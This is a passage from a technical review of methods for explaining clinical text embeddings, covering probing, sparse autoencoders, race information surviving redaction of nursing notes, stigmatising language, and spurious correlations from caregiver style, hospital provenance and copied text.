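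Different explanation methods can also highlight different tokens for the same predicted label, according to earlier evidence cited in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026). With real notes, there is no correct answer to compare the highlighted tokens with.

Studies with clinicians mostly measure whether an explanation is clear or useful. For *TT-XAI* (2025), three medical experts rated ten pairs of explanations for clarity and clinical usefulness without knowing which method had produced them, and the researchers tested faithfulness separately by deletion. *Reverse Probing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues in which written explanations were better for clinical decisions than raw Shapley-based scores. But a language model can write a convincing explanation of a prediction even when the explanation is unfaithful,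 so written explanations need a deletion test even more than lists of words do.

### Probing classifiers

Unlike attribution, which starts from the words, probing tests what information the vectors contain. A researcher trains a simple classifier to predict a known property of each note from the vectors that a frozen model produces. If the classifier does well on new notes, the vectors contain information about that property.

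Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, probed 11 open Qwen and Gemma models with 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They averaged each model's internal vectors over all the tokens in a note, then trained a logistic regression to predict which of 17 broad disease categories the main diagnosis fell into. For ten of the models, the average AUC was between 0.90 and 0.93. Discharge summaries usually state the diagnosis, so it is unsurprising that the vectors reflect it.

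The main weakness of probing is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. In the two-number example, suppose a probe finds that smokers' vectors differ from non-smokers' along the direction (0.4, 1). Moving the patient from (3, 1) to (3.4, 2) makes the probe classify the patient as a smoker. The risk score is still 3.4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.3, so the predictor does not use the smoking status contained in the vector.

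Vaidyanathan and colleagues found something similar in real models. A probe could read the disease category about equally well from nearly all layers. But when they added a category's direction to the model's internal vector, the effect on its answer depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the effect was 0.283 in the most responsive layers and 0.022 in others where the probe worked essentially as well.

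Probes remain useful for finding out what a vector could reveal, whether or not the risk model uses that information. For example, they can detect a patient's race in redacted notes, which physicians have failed to identify by reading.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

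z = TopK(xW + b), x̂ = zD + b′

Here x is the embedding, and z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The matrix D then rebuilds the embedding as x̂, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Since each text can use only a few features, each feature will ideally come to represent one recognisable thing. If the embeddings are rotated, the dictionary can rotate with them and leave z unchanged, so the rotation problem does not arise in the same way.

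Holland and colleagues did this with abdominal CT reports from Stanford. A general embedding model turned the findings in each report into 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrote these as at most 40 active features from a dictionary of 8,192. To name a feature, a language model compared 20 reports in which the feature was strongly active with 20 in which it was inactive, and wrote a one-sentence description. The model then used the description to sort another 40 reports into the two groups. Holland and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of these reports correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

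By that standard, 88.6% of the report features they tested were interpretable at Stanford, and the descriptions still worked for 76.6% and 86.7% of them at two outside sites. One feature represents a cirrhotic liver with varices (swollen veins). An increase of one standard deviation in this feature was associated with 2.5 times the odds of a liver cancer diagnosis one to four years later, and with 1.6 to 2.6 times the odds in three groups of patients held out from the analysis.

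The 88.6% probably overstates how well the labels fit. Holland and colleagues tested only features that were already significantly associated with a later disease. The comparison reports were also easy to tell apart, because the feature was inactive in them. A feature labelled "metastatic disease" could pass even if it responds to any advanced cancer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and would class a test like this as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence would require near misses, such as reports of large tumours that haven't spread. The reviewers also cite experiments in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights sometimes got similar interpretability scores, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

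A feature can also be inactive when the finding it represents is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature activates instead of a broader one in some cases that the broader one should cover. For example, a "heart failure" feature might stay at zero for a patient with diastolic heart failure because a more specific feature is active. A doctor who looked only at the broader feature could wrongly conclude that the patient did not have heart failure.

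The features can also predict less well than the embeddings they came from. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) compares the two in a model of coded events from patient records, without clinical notes. The first three rows of the table are Holland and colleagues' averages over 141 diseases, and the other rows are from Sainsbury and colleagues.

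| Input | AUC with original vectors | AUC with sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports (text) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| CT images | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laboratory values | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Coded events, intensive care (eICU) | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| Coded events, intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Coded events, outpatients (INSPECT) | 0.800 | 0.697 |

In Holland and colleagues' comparison, predictive performance fell most for text, from 0.72 to 0.63. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the reports lost about 40% of their predictive value, even though the autoencoder had reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the embeddings it was developed on. The variation it missed may include rare but important findings, or the predictor may have struggled with so many columns. Sainsbury and colleagues at first found that sparse features predicted death better than the original vectors, but only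 when the model had the patient's full sequence of events. The advantage disappeared when they restricted the input to a window that could not reveal the outcome.

A readable feature may also be irrelevant. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), one of the best-described features (F1 of 0.94) of an autoencoder trained on medical text represents taste sensations. This feature is unlikely to help a model predict death in intensive care.

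### Whether changing a feature changes the prediction

Sparse features allow a more direct test of what a model uses, because researchers can change one and observe the result. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) trained autoencoders on two layers of a clinical BERT encoder and predicted death within 30 days of discharge. About half of the features could be matched to one or more diagnosis codes. In one real note, suppressing features that reflected artefacts of the text corrected a false alarm while keeping the clinical evidence. A single case doesn't show how often this works, but it illustrates a correction that a hospital could make with named features and not with raw coordinates.

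In a larger test of their disease directions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues built each direction from sparse features, added it to the model's internal vector, and asked the model to choose the disease category of a note. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the correct answer rose by 0.069 from a baseline of 0.376. After subtracting the effect of random directions of the same size, 0.044 of that rise was specific to the disease. They also used directions from the wrong category as a control.

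They conclude that all 11 models causally use these directions, which is stronger than their results support. In two of the Gemma models the confidence interval includes zero, and in a small medical version of Gemma the direction did no better than random ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues object more generally that changing an internal vector can open a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model would have used that route by itself.

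In a blinded test in the same study, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers to musculoskeletal questions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues predicted that the raters would prefer the answer with the stronger activation of the musculoskeletal direction. The prediction was right for 56% of all pairs, which could easily be chance, and for 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activation. This suggests a link between activation and clinical judgement, but the test measured only which answer the raters preferred, and it covered only one specialty.

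### Embeddings designed to be readable

Another option is to give the dimensions a meaning from the start. *xMICD* (2026) represents all of a patient's diagnosis codes as one short vector in which each number is the similarity to a named diagnostic group. Rotating the whole space changes ordinary coordinates but not similarities, so these numbers have a stable meaning. Its predictions were about as accurate as those from conventional embeddings.

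The method works on codes and would be harder to apply to notes. A note that says "no sign of heart failure" may well have an embedding close to that of "heart failure", because both are about the same subject. The number for heart failure would then be high for a patient who doesn't have it, and the number's clear name would make the error more convincing.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder but trains it partly for search. One term of the loss is for rebuilding the embedding, and the other, the contrastive loss InfoNCE, is for matching medical questions with relevant documents. The features therefore have to preserve information useful for search as well as what varies most. The researchers also score each feature's description by whether it can be used to predict which texts activate the feature. A similar loss for risk prediction might recover some of the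 accuracy that Holland and colleagues lost on reports, though it could also encourage features that reflect shortcuts in the training data.

### Explanation and validation

Some people doubt that explanations are worth this much effort. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Evidence that it worked justified its use. On this view, a risk model that performs well on new patients in several hospitals deserves more trust than a less accurate model with a readable explanation. The problems with attention maps and word lists strengthen this argument, because an unfaithful explanation can make doctors trust a bad prediction.

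Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the opposite position, arguing that tests of a model's output are insufficient because biases and shortcuts can stay hidden in its internal representations. But one piece of evidence they cite favours validation. Researchers used a better test, without looking inside the models, to find that models with good exam results did worse than clinicians on realistic decisions based on patient records.

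The strongest reason to interpret the vectors is that validation detects only the failures someone has designed a test for. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 for 98% of the patients who die and 0.50, no better than chance, for the other 2%. The overall AUC is 0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.843. Researchers would be unlikely to notice the difference unless they already suspected a problem in that group and measured it separately.

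Testing on more patients doesn't expose a misleading pattern if the new data contain it too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The model would have scored well on other patients treated the same way, but a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers could see the problem because asthma was a named variable and their methods showed its effect on risk. An embedding has no asthma column, so a developer would have to find the effect by attribution, probing, or editing the patient's characteristics in the note and comparing the scores.

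None of the explanation methods is reliable enough to justify an individual prediction to a doctor, but a developer can use them to decide what to test. For example, one of Holland and colleagues' features is for surgical changes and implanted devices. If a feature like that contributes heavily to a risk score, the developer can remove mentions of tubes and drains from the notes, or test the model in a hospital that uses them differently, and measure how much the model's accuracy drops.

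## What the text reveals about a patient's race after redaction

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Write It Like You See It* that simple classifiers could still identify patients' race quite well from clinical notes after every mention of it was deleted, although physicians could not. Deleting these mentions before a model processes the notes is the simplest way to try to keep race out of a risk score, but it may not be enough.

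### Predicting race from redacted nursing notes

The study used nurses' notes from two hospitals. MIMIC-III supplied about 669,000 notes on 28,032 patients in Boston, and Columbia University Medical Center in New York supplied about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients. All the patients had described themselves as Black or white. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

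To decide what to delete, the researchers trained a classifier to predict race from word counts and looked through its most predictive words for any that state race outright. They then removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "white" from all the notes. The Columbia notes still contained identifying details, so they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that indicated race, such as Harlem. The rule ignored capitalisation, so it would presumably also delete clinical information, such as "black" from "black stools", a sign of bleeding in the gut.

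The researchers joined all of a patient's redacted notes, counted the words, and trained logistic regression and XGBoost models to predict race from the counts. A combination of the two models worked best, with an AUC of 0.83 in MIMIC and 0.78 at Columbia. Its AUC stayed above 0.70 in every ward and disease group they examined.

Deleting more words helped only a little. The AUC in MIMIC fell to 0.76 without the common skin-related words, and was still 0.73 without the 25 most predictive words for each race. The rest of the signal must come from many words that each reveal little, so deleting enough of them to remove it would probably remove much of the medical content too.

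### What the predictive words describe

The table groups some of the words and phrases that Adam and colleagues found to be associated with race at one or both hospitals.

| Subject | More typical of Black patients' notes | More typical of white patients' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | sickle, asthma, hypertension, obese | hypothyroidism |
| Skin | Mongolian | reddened, bruising, pale, rash |
| Judgments of the patient | difficult, demanding | – |
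| Family, religion and language | family members, Baptist, Bible | husband, Russian, kosher, Hebrew |

Some of the disease words reflect real differences between the groups. Sickle cell disease, for example, is much more common in Black patients, and a risk model should take it into account. "Mongolian" probably refers to Mongolian spots, blue-grey birthmarks that are common in babies with darker skin. The AUC was about the same in adult wards as in neonatal intensive care, so notes about babies don't explain the overall result.

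The other skin words are more worrying. Black patients bruise too, so if their notes mention bruising less often, staff may be missing it. Redness and bruising are harder to see on dark skin, and dermatology textbooks contain few pictures of dark skin. Redness can be an early sign of a pressure injury, which is a particular danger for patients who can't move. Adam and colleagues say their analysis can't establish that nurses missed anything. If nurses did miss these signs, a risk model that uses their notes would lack that information too, and no processing of the text could restore it.

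Single words are hard to interpret as judgments of a patient. In MIMIC, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of white patients. Some of this difference comes from "difficult stick", which means that it is hard to insert a needle and appeared for 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of white patients. But "very difficult" was also more common for Black patients (4.9% compared with 3.9%). At Columbia, "demanding", which has fewer innocent meanings, appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients.

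The notes also described families differently. Among married women in MIMIC, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients, so marriage rates can't fully explain the difference. The researchers also fine-tuned SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific articles, to predict race. When they added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a Black patient's mother visiting, the model's prediction changed from Black to white. They saw this in several notes but don't report how often it happened.

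### Stigmatising language

"Demanding" is an example of stigmatising language, which labels, blames or judges a patient. Estimates of how common it is vary widely because researchers define it differently. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, searched MIMIC-III for a fixed list of words and found at least one of them in 21% of notes. The share was 24.2% for Black patients and 22.4% for white patients.

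Their list includes "compliant", "narcotics" and "combative", all of which can be plain clinical information. A head injury, for example, can make a patient combative. When the group removed the listed words from the training notes, the gap between white and Black patients in F1 for predicting death fell from 2.97 percentage points to 0.05. This suggests that the words contributed to the gap, but the gap was already small. The group also trained its model from scratch to avoid influence from pretraining, so the result may not apply to embeddings from a pretrained encoder.

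A classifier that uses context can avoid some of the problems with word lists. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, used a fine-tuned clinical encoder to label sentences from 18,646 birth admissions at two hospitals. They found stigmatising language in the notes of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of white patients. After adjusting for age, marital status, insurance and language, Black patients had 22% higher odds of having stigmatising language in their notes. Adjusting for details of the birth as well reduced the difference in odds to 16%.

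Positive language was also more common for Black patients, with 20% higher odds after the same adjustments. One possible reason is that staff wrote more about them, which would give the classifier more chances to find language of either kind. The difference in stigmatising language appeared in both shorter and longer stays, but length of stay is only a rough guide to the amount of text. The researchers used names and addresses to estimate race for the 45% of patients whose race was missing. Their categories are also broad, and their examples of language that portrays a patient as difficult include "Complained of itching on palms/soles".

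In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) studied how the meaning of such words depends on where staff use them. They searched delivery notes from Mount Sinai in New York and discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV for 55 terms that clinicians had rated as stigmatising or privileging. Three clinicians then labelled 1,015 passages from the delivery notes and 275 from MIMIC-IV.

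Although every passage contained a listed term, the clinicians labelled 54% of the delivery passages and 60% of the MIMIC-IV passages as neutral. "Difficult" was neutral in "a difficult extraction", which describes a birth, but stigmatising in "a difficult historian", meaning a patient who gives an unclear account. Stigmatising passages made up 19% of the delivery sample and 27% of the MIMIC-IV sample. The MIMIC-IV sample contained five passages for each term, however rare, while the delivery passages were a random sample of all matches, so the difference doesn't show that the Boston staff were harsher.

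Software that detects stigmatising language in one department may fail in another. In the study by Landi and colleagues, the best version of GatorTron had an F1 of 0.96 on delivery notes and 0.66 on MIMIC-IV. The study did not compare patients by race, so it is evidence about how to measure this language but not about which patients it is used to describe. Measuring it matters partly because, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out, staff can copy such terms into later notes, where other clinicians will read them.

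### Physicians reading the same notes

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients, five Black and five white, from redacted MIMIC notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. They were right for 70% of white patients and 37% of Black patients, so they answered "white" about two thirds of the time. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time.

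The physicians' results can't be fairly compared with the model's, because the researchers picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The model would also have scored about 50% on these notes. In the main experiment, it could use all of a patient's notes, an average of 24 per patient in MIMIC.

The survey suggests that a physician reading a nursing note is unlikely to recognise what it reveals about race. This weakens the case for relying on the explanation methods in the previous section to catch bias. Even if software correctly reported that "pale" and "husband" had affected a risk score, a physician might not realise that these words were also proxies for race.

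### The limits of deleting identifiers

US privacy rules have a different purpose from Adam and colleagues' redaction. Under the Safe Harbor standard, a hospital can share notes without removing race or sex, as long as it removes 18 types of identifier, such as names, dates and addresses.

Some of the researchers behind NYUTron examined what information remains in de-identified notes (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Paradox of De-identification*). They ran standard de-identification software on 222,949 notes from NYU Langone and fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts about the patients or their notes. It predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy, which is unsurprising if the notes still contain "he" and "she". The results for where patients lived are more informative, as the model had to choose among the five boroughs of New York City and "other".

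| Text given to the model | AUC for home borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| De-identified note | 0.784 |
| Original note | 0.828 |

Removing the identifiers lowered the AUC by only 0.044. The researchers explain this with a causal graph in which a patient's identity affects their address, their illnesses and the other details of their life that staff write down. Deleting the address cuts one path from identity to the note and leaves the others open. In their invented example, the patient's birth date and postcode have been blanked out, but a reader can still infer from her pregnancy and love of dressage that she is probably a woman from a wealthy area.

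They did not test race, but the same reasoning applies, since race is related to both illness and living conditions in the US. Mentions of sickle cell disease or a visit to a Baptist church would remain in a note after every racial term was removed. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) also cites evidence that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups.

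More thorough redaction would also have disadvantages. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how references to sexual orientation and religion affect language models' medical answers, points out that such details can matter for a patient's care. It also argues that a safe model should give the same answer when irrelevant details change, even if no one has removed them.

### Race in the embeddings

Adam and colleagues' best classifier used word counts, so their result shows that the redacted text contains information about race, but not how much of it an embedding would retain. An embedding is computed from that text, so it can contain no more of this information than the text does, and it may contain less. Averaging could dilute a single revealing word, as it seems to have diluted words that predict death in Mahbub and colleagues' comparison.

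The SciBERT results are inconclusive because the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict race, which shows little about a frozen encoder, and tested it only on MIMIC. SciBERT did worse than the combined word-count model, perhaps because the researchers counted a patient as Black if it predicted this for even one note. If SciBERT misclassified 5% of white patients' notes, and its errors were independent, this rule would misclassify 71% of white patients with 24 notes.

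Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They gave discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to the general model Llama 3.1 and extracted the vectors it computed before writing a summary. They trained probes on these vectors to predict which of five racial groups the hospital had recorded. The groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A probe was right about 32% of the time with the mean of the token vectors and about 23% with the last token's vector.

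The choice of pooling method therefore affects how well race can be predicted from a vector. Liu, Qu and colleagues suggest that the mean collects clues spread over many tokens. Hospitals may face a trade-off, because the mean was also the most accurate method in Cui and colleagues' epilepsy study. Adversarial training, which penalises a model when race can be predicted from its vectors, reduced the accuracy of race predictions from the last token's vector to near chance but hardly changed it for the mean.

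An accuracy of 32% is modest, and it can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.83 for two groups. In the same study, a classifier that guessed race from Llama's written summaries was right about 31% of the time and had an average AUC of 0.63, so the signal in the mean vector is probably also much weaker than the one Adam and colleagues found. But five groups are harder to tell apart than two, and Llama processed at most 1,024 tokens per patient. On the other hand, the researchers don't describe removing racial terms, so some notes may have stated the patient's race. The study is good evidence that embeddings can carry information about race, but it doesn't show how much would remain after redaction.

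Embeddings can also contain less demographic information than the data they come from. In *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026), a language model summarised patients' measurements in words, and the researchers embedded the summaries. Age and gender were generally no easier to predict from these embeddings than from the raw measurements, and sometimes harder. But the summaries contained none of a nurse's own wording, so this result may not hold for embeddings of real notes.

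### A simulated treatment decision

Adam and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a model could use the racial information in redacted notes. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults from MIMIC and randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that needed treatment, such as acute pain, so need was equal in the two groups. They invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. With a bias of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of white patients with the condition were treated, compared with 70% of Black patients with it.

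The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict these decisions from the word counts in the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition. They repeated the simulation 100 times and measured the gap in the model's recommendations for new patients. A 10-point gap in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10 points.

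A simple calculation gives a sense of why the gap shrinks. Suppose the model estimates the chance of treatment as well as the words allow. For a patient with the condition, its estimate is

0.80 − 0.10 × P(Black | note)

where P(Black | note) is the probability that the patient is Black, given the words in the note. If this probability averages 0.65 for Black patients and 0.35 for white patients, the average estimates are 0.735 and 0.765, a gap of 3 points. In general,

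gap in estimates = gap in training data × (0.65 − 0.35)

so a training gap of 30 points would give 9. If the notes identified race perfectly, the model would reproduce the whole gap, and if they revealed nothing, the gap would disappear. The values 0.65 and 0.35 are chosen to match the result, but the calculation shows how partial knowledge of race passes on part of a bias. Since the gap shrinks, this is not amplification.

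In the simulation, need was random and the treatment decisions were invented, so the words could help predict treatment only by revealing race. This is convincing evidence that redaction doesn't prevent a model from learning a biased decision. It can't show how large the effect would be in a real hospital, where need differs between patients and the notes describe it. The simulation's predictor used word counts, but a model that used embeddings could learn the same bias if the embeddings preserved enough information about race, and the size of the gap would depend on how much they preserved.

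### Whether a predictor uses the information

A probe can find information about race that a risk model doesn't use, as the smoking example in the previous section showed for smoking. If the treatment decisions in the simulation had been fair, the notes would have revealed race just as clearly, but the training gap and the expected gap in the estimates would both have been zero. Training favors using racial information only if it helps predict the training labels beyond what the rest of the note provides.

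If one method fails to predict race from a model's embeddings, they may still contain information about it. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a method that compares each patient with similar ones did little better than chance at predicting race from almost all the models' embeddings, but a small neural network could still predict it.

It can also be unclear what counts as using race. A model that predicts a higher risk of readmission for patients with sickle cell disease will do so mostly for Black patients, but for a sound medical reason. Removing everything correlated with race would also remove information about the disease, and could make the model worse for the patients the removal was meant to protect.

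To find out whether a model uses race, researchers have to change the racial information and see whether the prediction changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence stating the patient's race into a note. Describing the patient as Black lowered the predicted probability of death by about 16%, while describing the patient as white had almost no effect. This experiment tests how the model responds to an explicit statement of race, which a redacted note wouldn't contain.

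Another option is to change the model's internal vectors. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) did this in a general language model with seven billion weights and measured the effect on clinical tasks. Information about gender was concentrated in a small part of the model, but information about race was more spread out, so it is probably harder to change without affecting other information.

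A hospital can also compare the model's errors for Black and white patients, however information about race reaches the model. This requires knowing each patient's race, so a hospital that deletes race from the notes should keep the recorded value in a separate field for testing. Otherwise it won't be able to check whether the deletion worked.

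## Spurious correlations from writing style, copied text and hospital practice

Besides the patient's illness and background, the wording of a note depends on who wrote it, which template they used, how much they pasted from earlier notes and what staff had already decided to do. Any of these can predict an outcome in the training data but fail to predict it in another hospital or year.

### How a writing style comes to predict a disease

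Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe the problem with a causal diagram. In simplified form, Y is the patient's condition, C is the caregiver who writes the note, and X is the note:

Y → X ← C, with Y ↔ C

The condition and the caregiver both shape the note. The double arrow marks the association between them, which exists because hospitals send certain patients to certain staff. Feder and colleagues assume that this association can change when a hospital starts to use the model, while the frequency of the condition and each caregiver's way of writing stay the same. They also assume that part of the note's content is unaffected by style and contains all of the note's information about the condition. A classifier that used only that part would be equally accurate in a hospital that assigned patients to caregivers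 differently.

Suppose a cardiologist in Hospital A always uses a template with the heading "Cardiac risk profile". The hospital has 1,000 patients, including 200 with heart failure, most of whom see the cardiologist. Hospital B has the same number of heart failure patients, but doctors on all its wards use the template, whatever the patient's illness.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
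| Heart failure patients whose note has the heading | 160 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Other patients whose note has the heading | 80 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| Risk of heart failure if the heading is present | 67% | 20% |
| Risk of heart failure if the heading is absent | 5% | 20% |
| AUC of the heading alone | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A model trained on the heading in Hospital A would look useful there, even on held-out patients. In Hospital B it would give 240 patients without heart failure a risk of 67%, and 140 patients with heart failure a risk of 5%. A real model would also use words such as "ankle swelling", which would reduce these errors. But the more the heading helps during training, the less the model needs to learn from the symptoms.

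An embedding has no column for this heading, just as it has none for asthma, so a developer can't simply delete the shortcut.

### Estimating the note another caregiver would have written

If every caregiver had written a note about every patient, writing style would no longer predict the condition, and a model trained on all the notes would have to rely on their clinical content. Feder and colleagues try to estimate the missing notes.

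One of their methods edits embeddings. It uses the change between a patient's last progress note and the discharge summary. Suppose doctor A wrote both for patient i, and the aim is to estimate the summary that doctor B would have written. The software looks for a patient j with similar drugs and laboratory results, whose progress note also came from doctor A but whose summary came from doctor B. It then adds the change in patient j's embedding to the embedding of patient i's progress note:

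x̂ᵢ(B) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre)

If patient j's embedding changed from (3, 1) to (3.5, 4), the change is (0.5, 3). Adding it to patient i's progress note embedding, (2, 1), gives an estimated summary embedding of (2.5, 4). The new vector keeps patient i's diagnosis as its label and becomes part of the training data.

This method assumes a constant effect, meaning that the embeddings of similar patients' summaries would change in the same way if the same caregiver wrote them. The assumption fails if patient j became much sicker between the two notes, because the change in the embedding would then reflect illness as well as style.

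The other method has a language model rewrite a note in the style of another caregiver, using that caregiver's notes about similar patients as examples. Choosing similar patients helps avoid adding false details. For example, if doctor B mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model that saw a random selection of B's notes might add a false blood pressure reading to every note it rewrote.

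Both methods also require no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with similar recorded data, the choice of caregiver must not depend on anything else that affects the note. If a nurse sends frail-looking patients to a senior doctor and nobody records the frailty, the methods will wrongly attribute signs of frailty to the senior doctor's style. Each caregiver must also have treated enough comparable patients to provide matches.

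Feder and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT to identify medical conditions in MIMIC-III notes and tested it on notes from a 2010 research competition, which served as the unseen hospital. Adding the edited embeddings raised precision (the share of the model's positive answers that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. The embeddings brought no such gain on MIMIC notes, as expected from the diagram, because the caregivers' styles remain informative in the hospital where the model learned them.

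Four existing methods for making models robust also helped on the unseen notes, but less. One of them, reweighting, gives more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and condition. In Hospital A, each of the 40 heart failure patients without the heading would count as 3.8 patients. The model would then depend heavily on those 40 people, and a stronger correlation would leave even fewer. Having a language model write extra notes without any matching helped least.

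The published accuracy figures for the rewriting method come from restaurant reviews. The researchers selected training reviews in which mentioning food correlated strongly with the rating, then tested on reviews without that pattern. Accuracy was 0.64 with ordinary training, 0.68 with reweighting and 0.75 with rewritten reviews. On the original dataset, rewriting made almost no difference (0.84 compared with 0.85).

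Feder and colleagues' clinical results are good evidence that caregiver style can mislead a note classifier and that estimated notes can reduce the harm. However, the model had to find conditions that the notes described. The experiments did not test the harder task of predicting a later death or readmission.

### Pooling notes from several hospitals

Training on notes from several hospitals should make a model less dependent on any one writer, but the model can instead come to depend on differences between the hospitals. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses 4,405 social history passages from two sources, pain patients in Seattle and intensive care patients in Boston (MIMIC-III). Annotators had found drug abuse in 41.1% of the Seattle passages and 19.8% of the Boston ones. The gap probably reflects how the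 dataset's creators selected notes rather than how common drug abuse was in the two cities. A classifier can still learn to treat typical Seattle phrasing as a sign of drug abuse.

Ding and colleagues' remedy is to give a logistic regression the hospital as an extra input during training. The hospital variable can then account for the difference in rates, so the local phrasing doesn't have to. For a new note, the software calculates the probability as if the note came from each hospital in turn and averages the results:

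P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the hospitals z

If a passage scores 0.60 when treated as a Seattle note and 0.30 when treated as a Boston note, and each hospital supplied half of the training notes, its final score is the average, 0.45, whichever hospital it came from.

The group trained models on samples in which 50% of Seattle notes and 20% of Boston notes were positive, then varied these rates in the test data. They used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. When the test data reversed the training pattern, with far more of the positive notes coming from Boston, the adjusted model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary model's. When Seattle's share was even larger than in training, the ordinary model scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher because Seattle phrasing still helped predict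 the label.

The same group asked whether larger language models make the adjustment unnecessary. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how steeply performance fell as the hospitals' rates moved away from those in training. In one setting the slope was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.013 for Llama 2 embeddings and 0.016 for a simple list of the words present. Llama 2 was less sensitive than Sentence-BERT but hardly better than the word list, so pretraining on vast amounts of text seems to give little protection against this kind of shortcut.

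### Copied text

Clinicians often begin a note by pasting an earlier one. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplicated text in 104 million notes on nearly two million patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. About 54% of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes and the rest from other people's, though some of the text shared between authors may come from templates. The method misses paraphrases, so it probably underestimates the repetition.

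The duplicated share of text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020 in the four common types of note that Steinkamp and colleagues followed. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that notes at another academic centre became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018, while the redundant share rose by 11 percentage points. Redundancy varies even more by type of note than by year. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) put the redundant share in MIMIC at 97–98% for resident physicians' admission notes and 0.12% for one category of nursing report.

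In *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) applied two deduplication methods to hospital notes from a public database and trained deep learning models for four clinical prediction tasks. Removing duplicates usually did little harm and in some cases made the models significantly better. They also added duplicate notes to the input of trained models, and this alone turned some correct predictions into wrong ones.

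Averaging is one simple way this can happen. Suppose a note has two sentences of equal length. One describes worsening breathing and contributes 2 to the log-odds of death, and the other describes a stable heart condition and contributes −1. Their average is 0.5, a 62% risk of death. If staff paste the stable sentence three more times, the average becomes (2 − 4)/5 = −0.4 and the risk falls to 40%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

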